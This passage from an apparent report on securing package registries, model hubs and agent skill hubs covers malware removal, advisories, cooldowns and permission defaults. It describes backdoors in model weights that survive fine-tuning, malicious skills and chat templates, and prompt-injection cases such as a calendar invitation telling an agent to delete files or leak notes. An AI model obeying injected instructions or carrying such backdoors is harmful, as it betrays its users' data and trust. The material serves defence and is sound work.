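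The remaining MALFEX packages show how much a narrow response can miss. By October, img-to-native was gone from npm, but cdn-img-fetch, the package it used to fetch and run its malware, was still available. So was function-color, which contained no malware itself but installed function-flag as a dependency, so a moderator who examined only the package named in a report could easily have passed it. After confirming one malicious upload, a hub should check everything else from the same account, everything the upload depends on and everything that depends on it.

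### Reporting on Hugging Face and ClawHub

Anyone who reports a repository on Hugging Face chooses a reason and writes a description, which the site posts as a public discussion. The listed reasons are an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" and "other", so someone who has found malware has to pick "other" or the nearest fit. But the moderation team reviews reports about comments privately, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*.

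A public discussion warns visitors before the hub has acted, and it lets the repository's owner and other users correct a mistaken report. Public reporting suits disputes about licences or biased training data. It is a poor way to report malware because it also warns the attacker, who may replace the harmful files with harmless ones before a moderator sees them. If the repository contains illegal images, a public report draws attention to them.

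Hugging Face should add a malware category that sends reports straight to staff and immediately saves a copy of the reported files. It could put a warning on the page as soon as a moderator finds the report credible, which would keep the main benefit of the public discussion.

ClawHub's procedure is closer to PyPI's. Signed-in users can report skills, plugins and comments. OpenClaw encourages them to give specific reasons, such as suspicious installation instructions or an undeclared request for credentials. Moderators can hide or quarantine a listing while they investigate. They can also place a hold on a publisher, so that the publisher's new uploads start out hidden.

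As PyPI described it in 2024, its quarantine applies to one project at a time. A hold on the publisher is more useful against an attacker with many uploads, such as the ClawHavoc group, or a worm that spreads through one maintainer's account.

Neither Hugging Face nor ClawHub has published figures on response times comparable to PyPI's, so outsiders cannot tell how long they usually take to remove a malicious model or skill. In the cases already described, ClawHub took a day to remove the "clawhub" skill but at least six weeks to remove the one JFrog disclosed. Researchers chose to write about these cases, so they may not be typical.

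EU law may eventually produce better figures. The Digital Services Act requires online services to publish moderation data at least once a year, and the first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the Commission was also examining claims that Hugging Face gives access to tools for making abusive sexual images. But general moderation data may combine malware with spam and copyright complaints, so hubs should publish the median and slowest removal times for malware separately, measured both from the upload and from the first report.

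The evidence in a report also has to suit the type of upload. PyPI asks for a link to the suspicious lines, which works for scripts and the text of a skill. If a skill fetches instructions from another site, the report should include a saved copy of them. For a model that behaves badly, the hub should ask for the exact revision, input, output and settings so that a moderator can try to reproduce the behaviour. Trying to reproduce it will take much longer than reading a few lines of code, so these reports should have their own queue to avoid delaying reports of ordinary malware.

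### When a hub blocks the wrong project

In January 2018, npm's automated systems wrongly flagged a publisher called floatdrop. A staff member reviewed the flag and mistakenly removed the account. According to npm (2018), the incident affected 106 packages but involved no attacker.

Human review did not prevent the mistake, perhaps partly because removals had become routine. Staff used a tool that deleted an account and all its packages in one step, and they had taken such actions thousands of times in the previous few months (npm's incident report).

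The deletion also left the package names free for an attacker to register. InfoQ (2018) reported that npm responded by barring anyone from reusing a deleted name for 24 hours, which gave staff a day to notice a mistake and restore the package. Quarantine avoids this problem because the project keeps its name.

Seven years later, npm blocked stylus, a widely used tool for writing web page styles. A stylus maintainer's account had published an unrelated malicious package. npm banned the account and consequently treated every package associated with it, including stylus, as malware. It replaced stylus with an empty placeholder, which broke software that depended on it. Checkmarx's *When Vigilance Causes an Outage* could not establish whether a person or an automated system had made the decision.

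npm had good reason to suspect anything the account might publish next, but much less reason to block versions of stylus that people had already used safely. A hub in this position should stop the account from publishing, check its recent releases and leave older versions available.

Wrongly blocking a popular project can affect more people than an attack. Quarantining the whole LiteLLM project for an hour would make about 102,000 installs fail, at its usual rate of 1,700 a minute. Leaving a malicious version up for the same hour would lead to about 47,000 downloads of that version.

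Suppose an administrator needs an hour to check a report about such a project. If a malicious download does 100 times as much harm as a failed install, the administrator should quarantine the project first whenever the chance that the report is correct exceeds 102,000 ÷ (47,000 × 100), or about 2%. If it does only ten times as much harm, the threshold is about 22%. The ratio is a matter of judgment, but stolen cloud credentials can cause a company weeks of work, whereas most failed installs take up an hour or two of someone's time. A report that links to convincing evidence should usually exceed either threshold.

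The hub can further limit the harm from a mistaken block by blocking only the suspicious version. Most installers would then choose the previous version, and only users who specifically requested the new one would see a failure. In 2024, PyPI considered this option but put it off as too complex, because it expected malicious releases of established projects to be rare. Such releases have since become some of the most damaging attacks on the registry. PyPI quarantined the whole Telnyx project in March 2026, but in November The Hacker News described a quarantine of the two malicious agent-framework versions, so PyPI may now be able to block individual releases.

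A registry that blocks a single version should also stop new uploads to the project until the owner has regained control. The attackers who hijacked the agent framework used different file names in their second version, so a search for the first version's files would have missed it. Hugging Face could similarly serve a model's last revision from before the suspicious change, and ClawHub could do the same for skills.

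### False reports as a weapon

If reports can take a project offline, people will be tempted to file false ones. A company could try to block a rival's package on launch day, or a group of users could try to remove a model they dislike. Attackers might report the security tools that detect them.

Requiring a login makes abusive reporting harder, and ClawHub also warns that it may act against accounts that do it. But neither measure stops someone who opens 50 new accounts. PyPI's proposed thresholds counted a report from at most one ordinary user, so ordinary users could not trigger a quarantine without a trusted reporter.

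The thresholds would have been less effective against someone who hijacked a trusted reporter's account, because the attacker could have supplied the other report from a newly created ordinary account. They would have protected better against honest mistakes, but only if the second person had checked the code independently instead of repeating the first person's claim. Hubs should therefore require trusted reporters to log in with passkeys and limit how many projects each can help quarantine in a day without staff approval.

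The threshold should also depend on what the hub is blocking. One trusted report is enough to quarantine a new upload with hardly any users, because a mistake would inconvenience almost nobody before a moderator checked it. One report is probably also enough to block the newest version of a popular project while leaving older versions available. To quarantine an entire popular project, the hub should require a second trusted report or a staff member's decision.

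Mistakes will still happen, and the damage depends on how quickly the hub reverses them. The hub should immediately tell the owner which files look suspicious and how to reply. PyPI had contacted more than 20 owners about rule violations by the end of 2024, using prepared messages to save time. Someone who can lift a quarantine should be on call whenever software can impose one, including at weekends.

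EU users dissatisfied with Hugging Face's answer to a complaint can take the dispute to a certified outside body, according to ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right*. This could help someone who disagrees with the hub about whether a model breaks its content rules, but it would be far too slow for a maintainer whose users currently can't install anything.

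## Warning users and dealing with copies after removal

The malicious versions of LiteLLM had more than 119,000 downloads before PyPI blocked them. The block stopped new downloads, but copies already installed could still run, and stolen credentials worked until their owners replaced them.

Uninstalling the package may not be enough either. The compromise of Trivy that led to the LiteLLM attack also led to a worm called CanisterWorm, which leaves a back door running in the background. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Leafnoise/Mirage package* (2026) recommends treating any computer with an infected package as fully compromised. In a 2020 advisory reproduced in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, GitHub told victims of another npm package to replace every password and key from a different computer, since an attacker who still controls the original computer could steal the new passwords and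 keys.

The right clean-up depends on the attack. After attackers phished the maintainer of 18 npm packages in September 2025, the advisory for one package pointed users to a clean version numbered just above the bad one, so that ordinary updates would replace the malware. According to the copy of that advisory in GCVE, users also had to clear their installer's cache and rebuild any website code that included the package. For a later wave of the Shai-Hulud worm, GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Mon-Package-React-Typescript package* (2025) recommended going back to earlier versions instead. The order of the steps can matter too. The May 2026 worm deleted files when a token stopped working, so victims had to remove the malware before revoking the token. A hub should therefore write separate instructions for each attack.

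### How registries publish warnings

Registries mostly warn users through advisories, which are short, machine-readable public records that list the affected package and versions. Security flaws have long had such records, numbered under a shared system called CVE. Malware generally doesn't qualify for a CVE number, and the evidence tends to disappear when the registry deletes the package. For this reason, GitHub (2022) began publishing separate malware advisories.

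The largest shared collection is the *malicious packages* database of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Anyone can submit a report, and the database can automatically import reports from organisations whose detections are usually right. Each report has an identifier starting with "MAL-". For example, the LiteLLM attack is MAL-2026-2144, and a single identifier covers both hijacked versions of Axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests.

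A developer can check a project against these records with an audit command, such as npm audit or Google's osv-scanner. The command reads the project's lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package the project uses, and looks up each one. Douglas (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API*, tested such a scanner with a harmless package that had the same name as a known typosquat. A harmless package was enough because the scanner compares names and versions, not contents.

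An audit of the current lockfile can miss an earlier infection. If a build server installed a hijacked version on Monday and updated to a clean one on Tuesday, an audit on Wednesday would find nothing wrong, although the malware may have already stolen the server's credentials. Teams should also check older lockfiles, which most projects keep in their version history.

GitHub can run the check automatically through Dependabot, a service that monitors a project's dependencies. Until July 2026, Dependabot's malware alerts covered only npm. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026) announced that the alerts would also draw on OpenSSF's reports, and they now cover eight package ecosystems, including PyPI. But project owners have to switch the alerts on, and those who have never thought about malware are the least likely to do so.

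npm also leaves a placeholder, an empty package with a notice, under the names of many packages it removes for malware. The placeholder stops anyone else from taking the name and explains the removal to people who visit the page. It does not reach someone who installed the malware last month and has no reason to look.

### Missing and mistaken advisories

If a registry removes a package without publishing an advisory, an audit gives a clean result to people who still have it. This was one of the problems with the MALFEX packages on npm. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reported that advisories did not cover some of the threats.

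The attacker also quickly replaced the packages that npm removed. According to The Hacker News' *MALFEX npm Package 'imgdecode' Hides Shellcode Loader in Windows Native Addon* (2026), npm removed two of the packages on 28 September, and replacements for both appeared about 35 hours later. A third package, which the removed ones had used to fetch their malware, stayed up for almost ten more days. On 30 September, the attacker published another package, imgdecode, from the account malfexteste8, having already used malfexteste2, malfexteste3 and malfexteste4. On 17 October, imgdecode was still available and had 979 downloads.

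Douglas writes that most malicious packages get an entry in the shared database within three days, but offers no data. Even if he is right, the exceptions can be serious, since function-flag, the most downloaded MALFEX package, had been on npm since July 2024. A hub could close part of the gap by not letting moderators complete a malware removal without publishing an advisory.

Publishing advisories faster also means publishing more wrong ones. On 26 May 2026, the database withdrew 157 false reports from Amazon Inspector, an automated security service, according to Gooding's *OSV Withdraws 157 Malware Reports After Automated False Positives*. One of them concerned FastAPI, a widely used Python tool for building web services. Amazon Inspector had flagged it because a new release added an undocumented dependency, according to the record preserved by Vulners. That is a reasonable ground for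 suspicion, but honest maintainers also add dependencies without documenting them. False reports can stop builds and leave maintainers to prove that their project is clean.

GitHub nevertheless publishes the malware reports it imports without human review, because a package may be stealing credentials while the report waits. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* describes three protections against bad data:

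- Each import has a maximum number of new advisories. If a batch exceeds it, the software publishes none of them and alerts a staff member.
- Every advisory records exactly which outside report it came from.
- Staff can withdraw a whole batch in one step.

The limit should catch a flood of false reports, but it would not stop a single false report about a popular package. A hub could publish warnings automatically for uploads with few users and ask a staff member to confirm the rest, as it might for quarantine.

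Correct advisories can also trigger false alerts. GitHub once paused Dependabot's malware notifications because companies were getting alerts about their own private packages, which shared names with malicious public ones. The same could easily happen with skills, since many companies will have a private skill called something like "code-review". An advisory for a skill should therefore include the publisher's name and a fingerprint of the files.

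### Copies on mirrors

Mirrors are servers that copy a registry's packages, usually to speed up downloads within a particular country or company. They regularly fetch new packages but don't always copy deletions. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found many malicious packages on PyPI mirrors around the world and noted that Bandersnatch, a common tool for building mirrors, may leave deleted packages in place.

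A later study, *IntelliRadar* (2024), found 1,012 malicious packages across five Chinese mirrors of PyPI in the first half of 2024, and the mirrors' maintainers confirmed the findings.

| Mirror | Malicious packages found |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua | 781 |
| Tencent | 168 |
| Douban | 53 |
| BFSU | 9 |
| Aliyun | 1 |

All five mirrors copy the same registry, so the differences between them suggest that the problem comes mainly from how each one handles deletions, and that a careful operator can almost eliminate it. PyPI did not formally notify mirrors when it removed a package. A registry could publish a feed of removals with very little effort, and mirrors could delete whatever appeared in it.

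It is harder to establish how long the copies remain in use. The 2023 study examined download records for 861 malicious files and found that 72.34% had a long "residual period", the time from discovery to the last download. But those records came from Google Cloud, where PyPI publishes its download logs, so the figure probably reflects delays at PyPI more than survival on mirrors. A single download by a researcher could also extend the period by months.

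Surviving copies are useful to researchers. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) searched 23 mirrors of npm, PyPI and RubyGems for packages that the registries had deleted. Using mirrors and other sources, the researchers obtained 9,141 of the 23,730 malicious packages they knew about. A registry that wants mirrors to delete malware should keep its own archive for vetted researchers, or there will be fewer real examples for training scanners.

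### Disabling installed copies remotely

Browser makers can do more than warn users. Chrome and Firefox regularly download a blocklist of harmful extensions and switch off any that the user has installed. The user doesn't have to read an advisory, run an audit or even know there is a problem.

This power would have done little to help the LiteLLM victims, whose credentials were stolen soon after installation. It is more useful against continuing harm, such as a program that mines cryptocurrency or a skill that steers its users' investments for months.

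Remotely disabling installed copies can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In February 2021, Google disabled The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension with about two million users, after a new owner had added suspicious code. The extension put unused tabs to sleep, and many people lost their tabs when it stopped working. In 2019, Mozilla let a certificate for Firefox add-ons expire, and the browser switched off nearly all of them, including a security tool in Tor Browser, which is based on Firefox. Remote control over copies can also be used for purposes other than security. In 2009, Amazon deleted copies of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles because the seller had no right to publish the book. A government could demand the same for a tool it dislikes.

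Package registries have strong reasons not to disable libraries remotely. A library is part of the program that uses it, so disabling it would usually stop the program, which might be a hospital's booking system. If registries had remotely disabled FastAPI because of the false report, they would have done more damage than most malware does.

Skills are more like browser extensions, because an agent can drop one skill and keep using the others. Disabling skills remotely seems justified if the hub does it only for confirmed malware and leaves the files in place. The user should see the reason and be able to turn the skill back on. The hub should also publish every case in which it disables a skill, so that outsiders can notice if it starts doing so for commercial or political reasons.

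### Reaching the users of models and skills

Hugging Face can't email everyone who has downloaded a model, because people can download most public models without logging in. But users who request access to a gated model share their username and email address with its owner, who could then warn them. This helps when an honest owner discovers a fault, but if the owner is the attacker, the hub has to send the warning itself.

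Hugging Face could reach many other users through its libraries, which normally contact the hub when a program loads a model by name, even if the files are already on the machine. The hub could return a warning with a link to an advisory. Programs that load the files directly from disk would not receive the warning.

The page of a removed model should also explain what happened. Hugging Face kept GPT-4chan's page up with a notice describing the misuse that had led the company to disable access. For malware, the notice should list the affected revisions and dates so that people who used the repository can tell whether to replace their passwords. On ClawHub, owners may be able to see why moderators acted against a listing, but the people who installed the skill need that information more. If they find only a "not found" page, they could easily think the author had lost interest.

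An agent could check for itself before loading a skill:

1. The hub publishes a signed list of revoked skills, with each one's publisher, name, versions and fingerprint.
2. The agent's software downloads the list every hour or so and keeps the latest copy in case the hub is unreachable.
3. Before it puts a skill's text into the model's context, the software computes the skill's fingerprint and looks for it in the list.
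4. If it finds a match, it leaves the skill out and shows the user the reason.

The list would be small. A common type of fingerprint is 32 bytes, so the fingerprints of the 206 skills that ClawHub's scanner rated malicious in May would fit in about 7 kilobytes. Downloading the whole list also protects privacy, because users don't have to tell the hub which skills they have. Ordinary software has to do the check, not the language model, because a malicious skill could contain text meant to make the model skip it.

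Such a list would help more with skills than with packages, because a malicious package often does its damage once, during installation, whereas an agent may consult the same skill every day. The fingerprint would also catch exact copies from elsewhere, such as most of the forks among the 487 repositories AIR Security found in November. It would miss a copy with one reworded sentence, so the hub would still have to search for near-copies and add them to the list.

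### What happens to a removed model's derivatives

People who download a model often publish altered versions of it. They may train it further (a fine-tune), combine its weights with those of other models, for example by averaging them (a merge), or compress it by storing its weights less precisely so that it fits on a smaller machine. These versions stay online when the hub removes the original, and whether they are dangerous depends on why the hub removed it.

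| Reason for removing the original | Exact copy | Compressed version | Fine-tune | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a pickle file | Dangerous | Probably clean | Probably clean | Probably clean |
| Malicious conversation template | Dangerous | Often dangerous | Often dangerous | Possibly dangerous |
| Backdoor in the weights | Dangerous | Usually dangerous | Often dangerous | Possibly dangerous |
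| Model built to harm someone | Harmful | Harmful | Usually harmful | Often harmful |

These are rough expectations, not measurements. Malicious code in a pickle file can run when someone opens the file, even to convert it to another format, but the converted file normally contains only the weights. A malicious template usually survives conversion because conversion tools copy templates along with the weights. Backdoors can also survive further training, as they did in the experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, so a hub shouldn't assume that fine-tuning has removed one.

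Withdrawn models reappear quickly. In April 2024, a team at Microsoft released a language model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users who had already saved the weights put copies and compressed versions back on Hugging Face, which the model's licence allowed. After models for generating images of real people were removed from Civitai, thousands of them also reappeared on Hugging Face.

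Nobody can recall open weights the way a carmaker recalls a car. The file runs on the user's machine without any connection to the hub, so the hub cannot disable it. No one has a list of the copies, and each is very easy to duplicate. Even a blocklist in the most popular software would not stop determined users, who could remove the check from open-source code or use another program.

A hub can still limit copies on its own site by computing a fingerprint for every file in a removed model and refusing any upload that matches. This stops people from reposting the files unchanged, which takes no skill, and causes practically no false alarms. But compressing a model or training it for a few more minutes changes the fingerprint completely, so matching would have caught the unmodified copies of WizardLM-2 and none of the compressed ones.

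Lineage records can identify some derived models that fingerprints miss. Hugging Face has a metadata field where publishers name the original model, and it uses this field to list that model's known descendants. When it removes a model for a backdoor, it could put a warning on each descendant's page and write to the owners. For a model built to harm someone, it could also disable the descendants and let their owners appeal.

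Publishers fill in these records themselves, so anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the field blank. The hub could check for this by comparing the weights of new uploads with those of removed models, since a light fine-tune usually changes most weights very little. Checking all 3.2 million models would take a lot of computation, but a hub would need to check only new uploads with the same architecture as a removed model.

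## Setting safe defaults for installed code and agents

Much of this clean-up would be unnecessary if malicious code never ran on the user's machine. npm users have long been able to block install scripts by adding an option to the install command, but Robert, who compares the defaults of several package ecosystems, has almost never seen it used in production. Blocking the scripts by default would protect not only people who have read about the danger, who are the main ones the option protects, but also developers who have never heard of install scripts and build servers that nobody has checked in years.

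Installers still need to be safe even when the rules for publishers improve. In a piece published by pnpm (2025), a newsroom's software team argues that npm's account reforms protect publishing but don't stop anyone from installing a malicious version that gets through.

### How npm stopped running install scripts

For about sixteen years, npm ran the install scripts of every package a project depended on, including packages the developer had never chosen directly. pnpm, an alternative installer that uses the same registry, stopped doing so in January 2025. npm followed eighteen months later with npm 12, released on 8 July 2026. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) lists three things that npm 12 no longer does without approval:

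- It doesn't run install scripts from dependencies. This includes the compiling step that npm used to start automatically for some packages, even if they declared no script. The project's own scripts still run.
- It doesn't fetch dependencies directly from Git repositories. A package from Git could include a settings file that replaced the user's Git program with another one, so it could run code even with install scripts switched off.
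- It doesn't fetch dependencies from other web addresses.

Few packages need install scripts. Semgrep's *RIP post/preinstall scripts* cites 2022 research that found them in about 2.2% of npm packages, though these include some very popular tools, such as the image library sharp and the browser-testing tool Playwright. Robert notes that Go and PHP's Composer have never run install scripts for dependencies, while RubyGems still does.

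npm 12 skips an unapproved script, prints a warning and completes the installation. This keeps most projects working, but it can postpone the error. As Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, explains, a package whose compiling step npm skipped will fail later, when the program tries to load the missing component. A stricter setting makes the installation itself fail, which suits build servers because nobody is watching for warnings there.

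A developer can approve the scripts that a project needs, and npm records the approvals in the project's settings. According to npm, each approval covers only the version that the developer reviewed, by default. If an attacker later hijacks the package and publishes a new version, that version's scripts won't run until someone approves them. Developers can instead approve all future versions, which is convenient but removes this protection.

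### What the new default stops

The Databricks study of malicious npm packages suggests that npm 12 is right to target install scripts. EconoTimes reports that attackers added or changed these scripts in 78% of the hijacked versions, compared with 4% of the packages they created themselves. Blocking the scripts would therefore have interrupted most of the hijackings, which accounted for nearly all of the recorded download exposure.

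The 4% figure probably understates how often attackers' own packages use install scripts. A new package has no earlier version, so a script in its first version may not count as "added or changed". In the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, 82% of malicious versions declared an install script. JFrog estimates in *npm v12's Biggest Security Change* that the three routes npm 12 restricts were involved in about 53% of malicious npm attacks over the previous year. These figures cover different periods and count different things, but they all suggest that the old default was useful to attackers.

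The new default protects only people who have upgraded. Most developers get npm as part of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In July, the npm team hoped to add npm 12 to the two Node.js versions with long-term support, but the Node.js release team had the final decision. StepSecurity (2026) found that the 4 August worm still relied on an install script, four weeks after npm 12 came out. Evidently, enough machines were still running older versions for it to spread.

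Other attackers have put their code in the part of the package that runs during normal use. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a fake copy of a data-sorting library that had no install script. Its malware started when a program used the library to store a value. The security firm Checkmarx sees this as a response to npm 12. The timing is consistent with that, since the package first appeared on 18 June, nine days after GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced the new defaults.

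In a campaign that OpenSourceMalware describes, importing a fake payments library was enough to run the malware. In September, attackers hijacked an OpenClaw plugin and a Python library from MemTensor, which makes memory software for AI agents. Antipov (2026) reports in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* that the malware in the plugin started when the user launched OpenClaw and the agent used its memory. It then searched the home directory and running programs for passwords and keys, including Hugging Face tokens. Blocking install scripts would not have stopped this malware, because it did not run during installation.

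Checkmarx's *npm v12 Lifecycle Script Limits* discusses whether the change reduces risk or just moves it elsewhere. The change does some of both. It makes a server that downloads packages without running them much safer, as well as a project with a malicious package deep among its dependencies that is never imported. In the 2026 attack on Axios, the malware was entirely in the install script of an added dependency, so npm 12 would have stopped it. A build server that installs packages and then runs the project's tests gains much less, because the tests may import the malware and give it access to the same passwords.

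Attackers can also avoid the installer. According to Phoenix Security, the August worm added malicious Claude Code settings to infected repositories, and these settings could affect people who only copied a repository to inspect it. An agent should not apply settings from a downloaded folder until the user says they trust the folder.

### Waiting before installing a new version

A cooldown is an installer setting that ignores versions younger than a chosen age. It protects against malware in any part of a package, as long as someone finds the malware before the wait ends.

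Suppose a project published version 2.0 a month ago and an attacker published a malicious version 2.1 this morning. An installer with a three-day cooldown checks the registry for each version's upload date, skips 2.1 and installs 2.0. If the registry removes 2.1 by tomorrow, the user never receives it and doesn't have to do anything.

| Installer | Setting | Default |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm, for JavaScript | Minimum release age | On since version 11 in April 2026, at 24 hours |
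| npm, for JavaScript | `min-release-age`, available since February 2026 | Off |
| uv, for Python | `exclude-newer` | Off as of April 2026 |
| pip, for Python | `uploaded-prior-to` | Off as of April 2026 |

The pnpm and npm rows are based on Robert, who considers a protection like npm's almost worthless to most projects while it is off by default. The Python rows are based on the PyPI report on the LiteLLM attack. PyPI recommends setting a cooldown once for the whole machine, so that it applies to every later installation.

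If half of the malicious downloads in the LiteLLM attack had come from installers with a default one-day cooldown, the cooldown would have prevented about 59,500 of them. PyPI could have prevented about as many by halving both the time to the first report and its own response time.

An operator can base the length of a cooldown on how long past malware stayed available. The malicious versions of LiteLLM, Telnyx and similar popular packages disappeared within four hours, so a one-day cooldown would have left a wide margin. But PyPI has taken about four days to handle some reports, and its longest delays tend to fall on weekends and holidays. Three days, the value in PyPI's example, would cover most weekends. A week would cover nearly every delay in PyPI's response, but not the time before someone reports the malware.

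Waiting longer than a week would probably add little. Malware that isn't detected in its first few days often goes undetected for months. The fake sorting library had been on npm for three months when The Hacker News reported on it, and function-flag lasted more than two years. No practical cooldown would have protected users from either. The evidence for short cooldowns also comes mostly from hijacked packages with many users, who notice problems quickly. A hijacked package with 200 users might go unreported for much longer.

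The usual objection to cooldowns is that they also delay security fixes, which is a serious problem when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. But the tools can treat fixes differently. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, a similar service, ignore cooldowns for security updates by default. npm warns users when the minimum age blocks a fix and lets them exempt chosen packages, according to its release notes.

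Each exemption gives attackers an opening, because a hijacked version of an exempt package can be installed immediately. The safest exemption covers only the version that a published advisory names as the fix. An attacker can write "urgent security update" in a package's description, but would find it harder to get a false advisory published. Exempting a whole package is riskier because the exemption still applies after the emergency ends.

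Another objection is that cooldowns could work less well if everyone used them. If everyone waited three days, nobody would be infected on the first day, so nobody would notice anything odd and report it. This worry has some basis, because users' reports sped up PyPI's response to the LiteLLM attack.

But much of the detection doesn't depend on victims. StepSecurity's automated monitoring, for example, flagged the August worm's releases within minutes of publication. And some people will always install new versions at once, because they need a fix or like to try new features.

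These replies are convincing for crude malware such as the worms, but weaker for carefully hidden code, which scanners may miss and users would discover only by running it. A registry that turned on cooldowns for everyone should therefore also pay for more scanning in the first few days and track whether the first report takes longer to arrive.

Hubs could apply cooldowns to updates of models and skills. When someone updates all their skills with one command, OpenClaw's installer could skip any version less than three days old. Hugging Face's libraries could load the newest revision that is at least a day old. The libraries would have to measure age from when the hub received the files, because a publisher can write any date into a Git repository's history.

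A cooldown inconveniences users more when a model is new, because people want to try a major release on the day it comes out and have no older revision to use in the meantime. Applying the cooldown only to updates would avoid most of that annoyance and still protect existing users against hijackings, though not against a new fake such as Open-OSS/privacy-filter.

### Loading a model without running its code

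Machine-learning libraries have made a change much like npm's. PyTorch's standard loading function used to let a pickle file call any function. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has loaded only weights by default, allowing the file to call only a short list of functions, such as those that rebuild tables of numbers and simple containers. If the file calls anything else, loading stops with an error.

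The developer can then add a single function to the list or switch the restriction off. Adding one function is much safer because everything else stays blocked, but a developer in a hurry is more likely to switch the restriction off, which is easier and works for every file.

The restriction blocks some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues found that restrictive loaders couldn't load about 15% of the popular Hugging Face models that still used pickle. In April 2025, PyTorch's maintainers also disclosed a serious bug in the restriction that let a malicious file run code in versions before 2.6, even when the user had asked for weights only. Safetensors is still the better choice, since its loader doesn't need a list of allowed functions.

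The other major libraries have different defaults:

| Library | Default when loading a file or model | How a user can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Loads weights only | Allow chosen functions, or switch the restriction off |
| Hugging Face Transformers | Prefers safetensors and refuses a repository's custom Python code | Set `trust_remote_code` |
| Hugging Face Datasets | Doesn't run a repository's loading scripts; version 4 removed support for them | No option |
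| Keras | Refuses arbitrary Python functions stored in its own model format | Switch off safe mode |
| NumPy | Refuses Python objects stored as pickle | Set `allow_pickle` |
| scikit-learn | No protection with the usual pickle-based loaders | Not needed; safer formats are optional |

The `trust_remote_code` option deserves the most attention from model hubs. Some new model designs work only with it switched on, and their pages often include a sample command that does this. A user who copies the command approves the repository's code without reading it, and perhaps without noticing.

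The approval also covers code that the publisher adds later, unless the user has pinned a revision. Transformers prints a warning when it downloads a new version of a code file, but the program continues. Hugging Face could copy npm and make each approval apply only to the revision that the user approved. An attacker who took over the repository would then have to persuade every user to approve the new code. This would also help users who copied the command more than another paragraph of warnings would, because it would work even if they never read the warnings.

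### What agents let a new skill do

Because a skill inherits the agent's permissions, the agent's defaults largely determine how much harm a bad skill can cause. The table compares the default settings of OpenClaw and two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in versions from early 2026. Users can tighten or loosen these settings, and the developers change them often.

| What a skill can reach | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
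|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Whatever the user's account can open | Can read the project; asks before editing | Can read widely; can edit only the project folder |
| Commands | Run directly on the machine in the owner's main session | Asks, except for harmless commands and those already approved | Run in a sandbox; asks before leaving it |
| Network | Open | Asks before visiting a new site | Off for commands in the sandbox |
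| Credentials | Any in the account's files, plus keys the owner has assigned to skills | Any that an approved command can read | Commands may read some, but can't send them out while the network is off |
| MCP servers and plugins | Plugins run inside OpenClaw's main program | Asks before using a server's tools; the server itself runs outside the sandbox | The server runs outside the sandbox |

OpenClaw is the most permissive of the three because its makers designed it as a personal assistant that can do nearly anything its owner can. It runs in a sandbox only if the owner sets one up. Claude Code mainly asks the user for permission, while Codex mainly limits what commands can do, which lets it ask less often.

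All three are weakest with MCP servers and plugins, because these are programs. The agent's software can ask the user before the model uses a server's tool, but the server is already running by then. In the infected MemTensor plugin, the plugin's own code started the malware without a command from the language model, so the user had no request to refuse. An agent should start each server in its own sandbox, with access only to the folders and addresses it needs.

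Skills can also let an agent act with fewer permission checks. A skill's main file may include a list of "allowed tools". In Claude Code, the agent can use the listed tools without asking while the skill is active, and all other tools remain available under the usual rules. Users could easily mistake the list for a restriction, so hubs should display it as a grant of extra permission.

### A permission list for a calendar skill

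A skill that tells its user what meetings they have this week and adds new ones on request needs very little access. On an agent with open defaults, it can read every document, run any command, contact any website and use any password stored on the machine.

To write a shorter list, a publisher can begin with the two things the skill does, which are reading events and creating them, and work out what each requires:

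| Resource | Inherited from the agent | What the skill needs |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Everything in the user's account | Its own folder, to read only |
| Commands | Any | None, apart from two functions: list events and create an event |
| Network | Any address | The calendar service's address |
| Credentials | Every stored password and key | One token, limited to calendar events |
| Actions that need confirmation | Depends on the agent | Inviting anyone else to a meeting |

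Calendar services such as Google's already offer tokens that cover only events, and others that allow only reading. The agent's software should keep the token and attach it to each request. The token then never enters the language model's input, so no prompt can make the model reveal it.

The last row is there because an invitation also sends a message to the invitee. A malicious version of the skill could tell the agent to create a meeting, paste private notes into the description and invite the attacker. The traffic would all go to the approved address, so a network rule would not block it. Requiring confirmation for invitations prevents this and still lets users add their own appointments without interruption.

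The list also limits the damage that text from other people can do. Anyone who knows the user's email address can usually send them an invitation, and the agent will read it. If that invitation contains instructions to delete files, an agent limited to this list cannot carry them out.

Permissions are harder to enforce for individual skills than for phone apps. A phone runs each app separately and can identify which one is requesting the camera. An agent puts the instructions of several skills into the same context, and the language model chooses actions based on all of them. When the model requests a command, the software can't reliably identify whether the calendar skill or a coding skill prompted it, so the calendar skill could use the coding skill's permissions.

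The simplest solution is to run the calendar skill in a separate agent session, with its own short list of permissions and only the part of the conversation it needs. The skill then returns its answer to the main agent, which should treat it as information, not as instructions, or the skill could still influence the main agent. This uses more computing power and may work badly for tasks that combine many skills, but it suits a self-contained skill like the calendar.

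### Whether people read prompts

A permission prompt only helps if the user considers it. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues found that only about 17% of participants paid attention to permissions while installing a phone app. In an online survey, 3% correctly answered all the questions about what the permissions meant.

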